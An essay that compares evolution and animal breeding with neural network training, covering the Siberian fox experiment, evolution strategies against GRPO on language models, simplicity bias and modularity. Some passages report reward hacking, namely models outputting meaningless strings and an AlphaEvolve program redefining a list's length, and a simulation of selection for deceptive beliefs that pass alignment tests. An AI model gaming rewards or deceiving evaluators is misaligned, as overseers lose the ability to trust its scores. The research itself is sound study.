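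The most interesting result for alignment came from a simulated cheetah that earned reward for moving forward quickly. Without compression, the cheetah often learned to tumble on its head or glide along on its back, which could earn about as much reward as running. With 4.9-fold compression, it learned only conventional running. When the researchers then increased gravity by 50%, the compressed network adapted faster because the uncompressed one first had to unlearn tumbling and gliding.

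Yudkowsky and Soares think the small genome pushed evolution towards simple, honest solutions that a network can do without. The cheetah result slightly supports this, since the odd solutions appeared when nothing forced the network to be compact. But the result concerns only a way of moving in a handful of training runs, and the compression was tiny compared with the real genome's.

The experiments also differ from evolution in how they find the code. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both the small and the large networks, and they fed what the large network had learned back into the code. Animals cannot write what they learn into the genes they pass to their offspring. The experiments therefore show that short codes for skilled behaviour exist, but not that natural selection could find them.

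So the size of the genome helps explain why humans have no inborn desire to spread their genes, in addition to the fact that their ancestors had no concept of genes. The human case shows how hard it is to install an abstract goal through a genome, but it doesn't show how hard it is to do so by adjusting the weights directly.

### The farm foxes

A famous experiment behind the comparison with breeding began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk, Siberia. Belyaev suspected that selection for tameness had caused the changes that dogs and farm animals seem to share, such as floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats. Biologists call this set of traits the domestication syndrome. If he was right, selecting for tameness alone would also produce the other traits.

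*Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes how the foxes were bred. Trut ran the experiment with Belyaev and took it over after he died. The experiment started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Experimenters tested each pup every month by offering it food and trying to stroke it, and gave it a final score for tameness at seven or eight months. Only the tamest bred, which by the 1990s usually meant no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. The team did not train the foxes, and kept most of them in cages with little human contact, so that any change would come from breeding.

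In the sixth generation, some pups began to whine for attention and lick the experimenters like dogs, and the team put them in a new top class, the "domesticated elite". *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* (Trut, 2017) puts the elite at 2% of that generation. The elite made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the 20th, and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations. The share was still about 70% in 2017, after 58 generations.

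To check that the tameness was inherited, Trut moved embryos between tame vixens and vixens from a separate line bred for aggression. The pups behaved like their genetic mothers. In one litter, the pups of a tame mother ran to greet people, and the aggressive vixen who had given birth to them growled and threw them back into the nest.

Other traits seemed to follow. Patches of white fur appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, then floppy ears and rolled tails, and later shorter legs and tails. In the standard account, tameness brought these traits with it in a species almost untouched by domestication. In *The silver fox domestication experiment*, Dugatkin (2018) describes the starting foxes as "what amounted to a population of wild foxes".

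*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the Soviet domestication experiment's founding foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 1800s. A Canadian fur promoter supplied 65 pairs to the Soviet Union in 1928. Photographs from 1922 show people holding and feeding the island's foxes. Some Canadian farm foxes had a floppy ear or white patches, and farmers had deliberately bred for the patches. Trut had never hidden that the founders came from farms and were tamer than wild foxes, but retellings often left this out.

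Lord and colleagues set three conditions for attributing a trait to selection for tameness. The trait should appear or become much more common when the selection starts, be more common in the selected foxes than in unselected ones, and be more common in the tamer foxes within the selected group. None of the physical traits met all three. White patches showed the largest difference in frequency, appearing in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones. Curled tails appeared in 9% and 1%, while ears that stayed floppy unusually long were nearly as common in unselected foxes (0.17%) as in selected ones (0.23%). In such small breeding populations, even large differences can arise by chance, because a few foxes with white patches may happen to leave many descendants. Nobody had shown that the tamer foxes in the selected line were more likely to have the patches. In rats bred for tameness,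 white patches and low fear were not inherited together.

Later work on skulls supports the same conclusion. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found that skulls differed more between wild and farmed foxes than between tame and unselected farmed foxes, although its samples were small. So much of the change in the farmed foxes' faces had probably happened before Belyaev began his experiment.

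The anthropologist Melinda Zeder defended the domestication syndrome in *Straw Foxes* (2020). *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (Gleeson and Wilson, 2023) summarizes her as arguing that finding domestication traits in the founders cannot refute the syndrome. This is fair, because the Canadian foxes had lived with people for decades, and their traits might have appeared during an earlier round of taming. But if they did, the Siberian experiment can't show that tameness caused the traits, which was the reason for citing it.

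In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Wright and colleagues objected that the three conditions were too strict and excluded changes that nearly all domestic animals share. They defended a small core of these traits, but agreed that there was little evidence that the same genes produce them all. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered that the evidence for even this core was weak. For example, studies of shrinking brains had compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which turned out to be feral descendants of early domestic horses. They accepted only tameness as common to all domestic animals, and tameness is part of what people mean by "domestic".

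Gleeson and Wilson think domestication syndrome is real but variable, and that its shared traits are not mainly correlated responses to selection for tameness. Captivity changes how males compete for mates, how much food there is, which predators matter and how much stress mothers are under. Similar pressures could produce similar traits in different species, even if nothing links the traits to one another.

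The floppy ears are therefore a poor example for the argument that training a model for one trait will change others. Correlated responses are real, and the foxes provide better examples of them. After 12 generations, the tame foxes had little more than half the stress hormone levels of a control group, and their pups first showed fear at nine weeks or later instead of six. These changes are closely connected to fear of people, which the breeders were selecting against. The foxes are much weaker evidence that selection on one trait brings a set of unrelated changes. Experiments on language models are needed to find out whether fine-tuning has side effects of that kind.

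The simpler lesson, that breeders who select for docility get it, is well supported. The tameness also extended beyond the cage test. Several foxes escaped from the farm over the years, and all came back. In 1974 Trut moved into a house with a tame vixen called Pushinka, who was agitated for the first few days but soon lay at Trut's feet and waited at the door for her to come home. But selecting for friendliness towards people who came to the cage didn't make the foxes gentle in general. One evening Pushinka ran at a night guard, barking like a guard dog, and stopped only when Trut spoke calmly to the guard. Tame pups also snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for a handler's attention.

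The speed of the change depended heavily on the founding animals. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, a genetic study of the foxes, cites the rapid response in the first ten generations as strong evidence that the founders already carried the relevant genetic variation. When Belyaev tried the same thing with wild river otters, few bred in captivity, and the project ended. The foxes therefore support a narrower version of the breeding argument, that selection can quickly make a behaviour common if some individuals already show it. Reinforcement learning similarly depends on behaviour the model already shows.

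## Selection and gradient descent compared, in mathematics and in direct runs

The foxes in Novosibirsk changed because people bred only from the tamest animals. Researchers can train a neural network in a similar way, by changing its weights at random and keeping the changes that lower the loss. Gradient descent instead calculates which way to move each weight. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that the two methods have the same average effect when the random changes are small enough.

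### From random mutation to gradient descent

Their procedure needs only one network and no slopes. In each trial, the computer adds to every weight a small random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The width of the curve, σ, sets the size of the mutations. If the loss falls or stays the same, the mutated network replaces the old one. Otherwise, the computer discards the mutation and tries another.

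Suppose a network has two weights, currently 3 and 4, and the loss is half the sum of their squares. The loss is now 12.5, its slopes are 3 and 4, and it is lowest when both weights are 0. The four mutations below are the same size, so they are equally likely.

| Change to the two weights | Change in loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| +0.002 and −0.014 | about −0.05 | kept |
| −0.014 and −0.002 | about −0.05 | kept |
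| −0.002 and +0.014 | about +0.05 | discarded |
| +0.014 and +0.002 | about +0.05 | discarded |

A discarded mutation leaves the weights where they were, so the average change over the four trials is −0.003 for one weight and −0.004 for the other. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 would make exactly that step. Neither of the successful mutations pointed straight downhill, and one moved a weight the wrong way, but their components perpendicular to the gradient cancelled.

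The proof extends this cancellation to any number of weights. Whitelam and colleagues begin with an equation for the probability that the network has any given set of weights, which changes as mutations carry it from one set to another. When mutations are small, only the average step and the average squared step matter. Over such short distances the loss is close to a straight slope, so half of all mutations lower it. Sideways movements are equally likely in either direction and cancel on average, which leaves a step straight downhill:

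average change in a weight = −(σ / √(2π)) × (slope for that weight / S)

S is the overall steepness, the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, which is 5 in the example. With σ at 0.01, the average changes are about −0.0024 and −0.0032, in the same 3 to 4 ratio. The squared steps do not cancel, and they appear as random noise around the downhill path. Dividing by S means the network moves equally fast on steep and gentle slopes, because the computer keeps any improvement, however slight.

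Whitelam and colleagues also analysed a more lenient rule from physics that sometimes keeps a harmful mutation. The probability of keeping one that raises the loss by ΔU is e^(−β × ΔU), so a larger β means stricter selection. The average is then:

average change in a weight = −(β × σ² / 2) × slope

This is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. With β at 1, the computer would keep the two harmful mutations in the example about 95% of the time. The weights would still drift downhill, but about 20 times more slowly.

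In a numerical check, the researchers trained a network of 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave. Under the strict rule, individual runs fluctuated around the path taken by gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. For a deeper network with 7,489 weights, the average of 100 runs also followed gradient descent closely. Under the lenient rule, individual runs barely resembled gradient descent, but their average still resembled it.

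The result holds only if mutations are small and the loss is fixed, so that the same weights always receive the same score. Mutations must be small for the same reason that the steps of gradient descent must be. If the four mutations in the example were a thousand times larger, all of them would raise the loss and the network would learn nothing. With mutations of intermediate size, a network can still learn, but it follows a different path.

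Natural selection meets neither condition reliably, and it includes processes that the proof leaves out. Most animals have two parents, whose genes recombine in each offspring, and Whitelam and colleagues note that methods in which members of a population exchange information do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Environments also change, as they did for the peppered moths. Animals also learn, and selection acts on what they do after learning. Their mutations alter a genome that is far too small to set every connection in a brain. In the proof, mutations alter the weights directly, and the computer scores those weights immediately.

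A weak objection to the evolution argument is that mutation is blind while gradient descent is directed. The proof shows that this difference disappears on average if selection acts directly on the weights. It does not address the strong objection, from Byrnes and Pope, that evolution shaped a genome while a lifetime of learning shaped the brain.

### Evolution strategies on language models

A developer usually trains a model once, so what happens in a single run matters more than the average over many runs. Researchers have recently run gradient descent and compared it directly with evolution strategies (ES), a family of methods that try many random changes to the weights and move toward those that scored best.

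In the version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied to language models, the computer makes 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise to each copy's weights. It scores every copy on the task and converts the scores to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each copy is above or below the average. It then updates the original model:

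new weights = old weights + α × average of (z-score × noise)

The step size is α. The update moves the weights toward the noise of copies that did well and away from the noise of copies that did badly. If four copies had the four mutations in the earlier example, their z-scores would be +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the weighted average would be (−0.006, −0.008), which again points straight downhill. None of the copies survives into the next round. The next 30 all come from the one updated model, which blends the whole previous generation in a way no animal does.

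Researchers usually compare evolution strategies (ES), which vary a model's weights, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that varies the model's answers instead. GRPO has one model write several answers to each question, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and uses gradients to make the better answers more likely.

Qiu and colleagues compared ES and GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Across seven models, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points and GRPO by 21.4. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, started at 0.1% accuracy. GRPO raised it only to 0.5%, probably because there were almost no correct answers to reinforce, but ES raised it to 14.4%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that random changes to the weights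 sometimes created a better model, which later rounds could improve further. In this respect GRPO resembles a breeder who can select only from existing variation, while ES resembles a population that also gets a steady supply of new mutations.

ES also seemed less prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers by rewarding it only for matching the length of a correct reply, such as "Red" for a question about primary colours. With GRPO, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers added a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. With ES, it did not do this in any run, even without the penalty.

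Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that ES rewards a group of slightly different models, so a trick that works only with one precise set of weights would fail in most of them and receive little reward. This is plausible, but they had no direct evidence for it, and the experiment covered one model and one easily gamed reward.

Selection does not always prevent reward hacking. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model rewrites computer programs and an evolutionary search keeps the better ones. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes reward hacking as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve. One user found that a program had created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. The language model that writes the mutations can invent tricks that random noise would rarely find, and many of them work reliably. An automated critic caught common loopholes before the search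 began, but others still appeared.

The advantage of ES in accuracy is also less certain than it first appeared. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared ES with GRPO on four tasks and two small models. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by a few points. On Countdown with a model of 1.5 billion weights, ES reached 53.0% and GRPO 56.4%, whereas Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3% and 14.8% for the same model. Results differ so much between implementations that neither study can establish which method learns better.

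Abdi and colleagues focused more on what the model lost. As they trained it on Countdown, they repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short description. Under ES, Countdown accuracy almost stopped improving after about 200 rounds, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, eventually by about 10% from its best level. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed steady. However, they used only one test of earlier abilities, and their GRPO runs, unlike the ES runs, included a small penalty for departing from the original model.

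### Similar scores, different changes

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) removed that penalty and trained a model with about 4 billion weights on four tasks, using 200 examples of each. The table shows the model's accuracy when they trained it on one task at a time.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 rounds | ES, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
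| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

The longer ES runs did best on every task but used about 11 times as much computation as GRPO, and the shorter ones used 3.7 times as much.

The researchers then trained the model on all four tasks in turn, using the shorter ES runs. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose slightly to 78.3% under GRPO. But on IFEval, a test of following instructions, its score rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 under GRPO. Average accuracy over three runs on Countdown, the first task, fell under ES from 74.5% just after training on that task to 64.9% at the end, while under GRPO it stayed at about 70%.

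Hoy and colleagues also measured how much each stage of training shifted the model's answers on the other three tasks, relative to the shift on the task trained in that stage. The ratio averaged 0.53 under ES and 0.23 under GRPO, but the ES figure varied too much between the three runs for its exact size to mean much.

The weights differed far more than the scores. After the first task, the distance between the original and trained models, measured as the square root of the summed squared weight changes, was 87.3 under ES and 1.0 under GRPO. Yet mixing the two final models' weights in various proportions caused no sharp loss of accuracy, which means that the two models are far apart but in the same broad region of good solutions.

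A random walk explains both findings. Suppose that the noise has nothing to do with the score. Averaging 30 random changes leaves a small random step in each weight, with a typical size of α/√30. In these runs α was 0.00075, so each step was about 0.00014. Random steps partly cancel, so 100 of them carry a weight only about 10 times as far as one, to 0.0014. That is tiny, but the model has 4 billion weights. The general formula is:

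expected squared distance = α² × T × d / N

Here T is the number of rounds, d is the number of weights, and N is the number of copies in each round. The formula does not depend on the task. The table compares the formula's predictions with the distances Hoy and colleagues measured.

| After training on | Random-walk prediction | Measured, ES | Measured, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.8 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
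| Mathematics | 122.8 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150.4 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| Reading questions | 173.7 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

Almost all of the movement under ES was therefore noise. Hoy and colleagues calculated that when the loss is a straight slope, less than one part in 100 million of a step's squared length lies along the gradient for a model of this size, even with a perfectly clear signal. The model still learns because the useful parts of successive steps point the same way and add up, while most of the random movement is in directions that hardly affect the score. Those directions also explain why there is no barrier between the two solutions, since moving from one to the other mostly undoes changes that made no difference to the task.

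This is consistent with the equivalence proof, which concerned averages. Averaging the final weights of many ES runs would cancel the noise, but slowly. By the same formula, it would take about 7,500 runs to reduce the noise to the size of the entire change that GRPO made in one run.

Similar scores can therefore come with different side effects. A score on Countdown constrains only the directions that affect Countdown. Gradient descent has no slope to follow in the other directions, so it mostly doesn't move along them, while ES keeps moving along them randomly. Some of these directions affect performance on chemistry or general knowledge. This resembles genetic drift, in which changes that selection neither favours nor opposes build up by chance. Unlike a correlated response, drift does not depend on which trait people select. Reasoning from genetic drift would have predicted the behaviour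 of ES well and that of GRPO badly.

It is less clear how much of the forgetting comes from this wandering. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that the gains from ES came from the larger weight changes, which were a small share of the total. Models whose weights had moved a long way still kept most of their other abilities when the training settings were suitable. Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier losses to overfitting, in which a model fits the details of a small training set too closely. Both earlier studies used only 200 examples per task. But Hoy and colleagues gave GRPO the same 200 examples without any loss on MMLU, and saw no overfitting on the tasks. A small training set may therefore cause harm mainly with ES. Researchers could test this by varying the number of examples while holding the mutation size and the number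 of rounds constant, which would keep the random walk the same length.

Ba and colleagues also found a side effect that favours ES. They measured how often a model's single answer was correct and how often at least one of 16 or 32 answers was, and these two rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another a tenth of the time, for an average of 30%. With 16 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve the first and has an 81% chance of solving the second. If training makes it always solve the first and never the second, its average rises to 50%, but it can no longer solve the second problem however many attempts it gets.

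Something similar happened under GRPO, though less completely. In the easier of two training setups, GRPO models did worse than the untrained model on both the 16-attempt and 32-attempt measures in 15 of 18 comparisons. ES produced smaller gains on single answers but improved the average on all three measures. A developer who compared only single-answer accuracy would have preferred GRPO and missed the decline on the other two measures.

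### Simulated populations of AI systems

The experiments above apply selection to the weights of one model. Other researchers simulate populations of AI systems in which successful systems leave more descendants. These simulations are closer to how developers build new models from popular old ones, but their results depend heavily on what the researchers assume.

In Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has two numbers: its effect on an alignment test and its real value to the world. Models with higher test scores have more descendants. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the test score but does harm. If ρ is the correlation between the two numbers, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection in the simplest version is:

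1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

With no correlation, a quarter of beliefs are deceptive, and with a correlation of 0.5, a sixth are. In another version, Eicher drew 10% of the beliefs from a deceptive cluster, and after selection 32% of the population's beliefs were deceptive. This increase follows largely from the setup. The deceptive and beneficial clusters had the same average effect on the test, so selection could remove the neutral beliefs, which raised test scores less, but could not separate the other two clusters.

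The simulation is more informative about combinations of measures, whose results are harder to guess. When Eicher updated the test to target common deceptive beliefs, the models' average real value fell. It rose when Eicher combined updated tests with mutation and steadily better evaluators, and the share of deceptive beliefs fell by about 9 percentage points without lowering test scores. These results are hypotheses that researchers could test on real models, since Eicher didn't train any. Nobody has shown that a language model passes on separate beliefs intact, as the simulation assumes.

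*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) starts from simpler assumptions and reaches a more surprising result. Copies of an agent must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%, and within a generation it rewards the same choice for every copy. Copies that chose the rewarded action multiply, and the others disappear.

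Always choosing the task gives an individual copy the best chance of reward, but if every copy does so, the first generation that rewards the rule wipes them all out. If a share f of the copies choose the task and each successful copy leaves m descendants, the average growth rate is:

log m + 0.8 × log f + 0.2 × log(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 0.8. Suppose that m is 2 and that eight of ten generations reward the task. A population with 80% of its copies on the task grows almost sevenfold, one with 95% grows 1.7-fold, and one with 100% dies out.

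Apart from the constant log m, this formula is the pretraining objective, an average of log-probabilities, whereas reinforcement learning usually maximizes expected reward. Brennan and colleagues confirmed the difference by training small networks with gradient descent in a version of the model with many situations. A network that learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and kept training on its whole history, came within about 0.1% per generation of the best possible growth. Networks that used reinforcement learning moved toward always choosing whichever action the environment rewarded more often, a strategy that would eventually cause a population in the model to die out.

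The result depends on all copies sharing the same fate. If each copy's outcome were independent, always choosing the task would be best for the population too, and selection would favor the same behavior as reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not eliminate every copy of a model after one bad round, so the result applies better to competition between deployed products than to a training run. Brennan and colleagues do not claim that their small networks show how deployed language models behave.

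The analogy between training and selection is mathematically exact for one network that undergoes tiny mutations, when the loss is fixed and the results are averaged over many runs. Human evolution had none of these features, so the proof cannot support conclusions about AI drawn from human evolution. Simulations can show what would follow if AI systems evolved in a particular way, but not whether they evolve that way. Even when selection and gradient descent reach the same score on the same model, developers have to measure the abilities that the score did not cover, on a model trained with the method they intend to use.

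## Experiments on predictions from genetics: simplicity, modules and inbreeding

Researchers have used neural networks to test versions of predictions from genetics that do not depend on the history of any one species. These predictions concern what random genes tend to produce, why bodies have separate organs, and what happens to a population that breeds only with itself.

### Simple shapes and simple functions

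RNA is a chain molecule, similar to DNA, that folds into a shape because some of its four "letters" bind to others. Many different sequences fold into the same shape. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, report that for sequences of 55 letters, fewer than 0.1% of the shapes account for half of all the sequences. These common shapes are also simple, meaning that they have short descriptions. A random sequence is therefore far more likely to fold into a simple shape than into any particular complicated one, before selection acts.

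The explanation isn't specific to RNA. Suppose two people both know the folding rules and want to send each other the names of shapes. They can each work out how common every shape is, so they can agree on a code that gives common shapes short names. In an efficient code, a shape with a probability of 1/8 needs a name of about 3 binary digits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 needs about 10. A common shape therefore always has a short description, and a shape without one cannot be common. Dingle and colleagues turn this into an approximate upper limit:

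probability of an output ≤ 2^(−a × K − b)

K is the output's complexity, estimated from how far a compression method can shorten it, and a and b are constants for the system. If a is 1, each extra binary digit of complexity halves the upper limit on the output's probability, so ten extra digits reduce the limit about a thousandfold. Some simple outputs can also be rare, because the formula sets no lower limit.

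The argument works only if the rules are simple. If the rules contained a long list of special cases, a short description could specify a very complicated output. Dingle and colleagues checked this with a system whose rules were a table of 1,024 random numbers. A few outputs still dominated, but they were no simpler than the others.

A neural network also turns a long list of numbers into behaviour by short, fixed rules. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis therefore predicted that random weights would mostly produce simple functions. They tested a small network with seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38.

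They drew random weights for this network up to 10 billion times. Some functions came up repeatedly, and all the common ones were simple. If every function were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. The curve that fits their results gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the rarest a probability some 39 orders of magnitude lower. The lower end is an extrapolation, since nobody could draw enough samples to observe it.

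Training might favour different functions than drawing weights at random does. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network a million times, from different random starting weights, to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each time, they trained it on 10,000 images and recorded its answers on 100 new ones. A network that fits the training images perfectly could still answer the new ones in 2^100 (about 10^30) ways, and the researchers counted how often each set of answers appeared.

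They compared these counts with what they would get by drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that got every training image right. Such draws are far too rare to find by sampling, so they estimated the result with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that closely matches random networks with very wide layers.

Gradient descent and random drawing had 913 sets of answers in common. These made up 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the probability under random drawing. For the most common sets, the frequencies under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close when the average set has a probability of about 10^−30. Gradient descent got 1.88% of the new images wrong on average, and random drawing got 1.61% wrong. The frequencies also matched fairly well for other network designs, for pictures of clothing and for film reviews.

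Gradient descent therefore found much the same functions that random guessing would have found, but far faster. This result describes the outcome of training, while the equivalence between gradient descent and tiny mutations describes the path to it.

Some other property of the networks could still have made them do well on new examples, because nobody had been able to change the simplicity bias much and see what happened. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, weakened the bias by using a type of neuron for which a wider spread of starting weights makes complex functions more likely. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. When the correct function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes on the test, although they had also learned the training examples perfectly.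 When the correct function was very complex, both kinds of network did badly.

A small change in the bias matters because there are so many complex functions. Each extra binary digit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If it also halves the probability of each one, the two effects cancel, and each level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the probability falls as 2^(−0.9K) instead, functions with a complexity of 100 are together about a thousand times more likely than those with a complexity of 0. Most functions that fit the training examples will then be complex and fail on new examples.

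The simplicity prediction held, and comparing the frequencies tested it because the two distributions could have differed. The researchers already knew that trained networks do well on new examples, so that part of the work explained a known fact. The limit comes from the mathematics of information, and Dingle and colleagues also found the bias in a model of financial trading. RNA and neural networks share the relevant mechanism, a simple set of rules that turns many inputs into few outputs. The prediction does not depend on inheritance, competition or a population, so its success is little evidence about whether training resembles evolution in those respects.

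The 2025 experiments are relevant to the worry that the simplest rule that fits the training data may not be the intended one. The networks with the stronger bias toward simplicity most often settled on a function simpler than the correct one. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Mingard and colleagues studied networks that sort inputs into categories, and they think much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases that training itself adds.

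### Why bodies have parts

Animals have separate organs for separate jobs, such as a heart and a liver. Biologists call a system modular if it consists of clusters with many connections inside them and few between them. Computer simulations of evolution usually produce systems in which everything connects to everything else. Alignment researchers are interested in this difference because a modular neural network would be easier to understand, and its goals might be in a part that developers could find and change.

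Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed an explanation in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). Natural environments change, but the new problems often share parts with the old ones. An animal that moves to a colder place has to keep warm in a new way, but it can digest food as before. Kashtan and Alon called this pattern modularly varying goals. They simulated it with tiny networks whose input was a grid four pixels wide and two high. Certain patterns in the left half counted as an object, as did certain patterns in the right half. One goal was to report whether both halves contained an object, and the other was to report whether at least one did.

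Networks that evolved under one fixed goal did not form clear modules. When Kashtan and Alon kept switching between the two goals, the networks evolved a separate module for each side and a small final part that combined the two results. Only the final part had to change at each switch.

They measured modularity with a score called Q:

Q = share of connections inside modules − share expected by chance

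Suppose a network has 20 connections, with 9 inside the left module, 9 inside the right module and 2 between them, so 90% are inside modules. If the same connections joined neurons at random, about half would fall inside a module, so Q is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A computer searches for the division into modules that gives the highest Q. Kashtan and Alon then adjusted this score for what randomly wired networks would get, because the search finds some apparent modules even in those networks.

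Modules should help because, in a network without them, changing one part disturbs everything else. If the part that needs to change contains a tenth of the connections, evolution has far fewer combinations to search. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) built a model simple enough to solve with equations. It suggested why varying goals can make evolution much faster as well as more modular.

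In 2022, a small team of alignment researchers tried to repeat the pixel-grid experiment and got tangled networks under both fixed and switching goals. They varied the mutation rate, the population size and the method of selection, but the networks were still tangled. They suggested that switching repeatedly between the same two goals may favour a tangled network that can handle that particular switch, and that a network would need modules only for changes it had not encountered before.

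This failure weakens the original result but does not refute it. The team used a simpler way of choosing parents than Kashtan and Alon had, and did not repeat their other experiment, which used logic circuits. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, did get modular networks on the same kind of task with switching goals, although the effect was weaker when the goals changed slowly. They also cite a study of bacteria in which species from more changeable environments had more modular metabolisms. However, the simulations of gene networks in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* alternated between targets and never produced greater modularity, even when only half of the traits had to change. Varying goals can apparently produce modules, but only under conditions that nobody has identified.

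Clune and colleagues mainly tested a different explanation, that connections have drawbacks. Nerve fibres take up space and use energy, and long ones delay signals. They kept the goal fixed and evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations, 50 times with a penalty for connections and 50 times without. The penalty was the summed squared length of the connections, and it affected selection only a quarter of the time. They then changed the goal once to see how fast networks that already met the first goal would adapt.

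| Result | No connection cost | Connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with the left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Typical share of patterns judged correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "at least one" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "at least one" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The networks became modular in an unchanging environment, and their modules then helped when the environment changed. Penalizing connections increased modularity even on a task that does not divide into parts, though by less. Combining the penalty with switching goals produced more modularity than either did alone. A follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), found that the penalty also led networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy. Networks evolved without the penalty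 did not do so, even when the task itself was hierarchical.

All these networks evolved by mutation and selection, but a small informal experiment tested varying goals with gradient descent. In one version, the network was trained to add two handwritten digits shown side by side. In the other, it was trained to multiply each digit by a number before adding, and these two numbers changed at random after every ten passes through the data. For the last ten passes, the goal in both versions was plain addition.

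To measure modularity, the experimenter replaced one digit and recorded how much the network's internal activity changed, relative to the size of that activity. In a perfectly modular network, activity in the half that handles the other digit would not change. The change averaged about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals, which suggests a modest increase in modularity. But only about four runs of each kind succeeded, some runs with varying goals learned nothing, and the experimenter was not satisfied with the measure.

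The prediction that varying goals produce modules is therefore close to untested for gradient descent. Language models are trained on many tasks that share subproblems, which seems to favour modules. However, training usually mixes these tasks together, so the network can learn one set of weights that handles them all and never has to rewire itself quickly. Ordinary training also lacks the mechanism with the best evidence, which is pressure to limit connections. Connections between distant neurons take up extra space and energy in a brain, but carry no extra penalty in an artificial network. If the analogy holds, developers who want modules should penalise connections, and should not expect modules to appear merely because animals have them.

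### Models that learn from their own output

Language models produce a growing share of the text on the internet, which developers use to train new models. In February 2023, the technology researcher Jathan Sadowski coined "Habsburg AI" for a system trained so heavily on the output of other AI systems that it becomes like an inbred mutant. The Habsburgs were a European royal family who often married relatives, and some of them had strikingly large jaws and poor health. The comparison predicts that models trained on their own output will deteriorate over generations.

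Inbred populations tend to be small, and small populations lose genetic variety by chance. Each generation inherits a random sample of its parents' genes, and any variant missing from the sample is lost unless mutation recreates it. In a standard model with N animals, the chance that two randomly chosen copies of a gene differ falls by a fraction 1/(2N) per generation, which is 5% for 10 animals.

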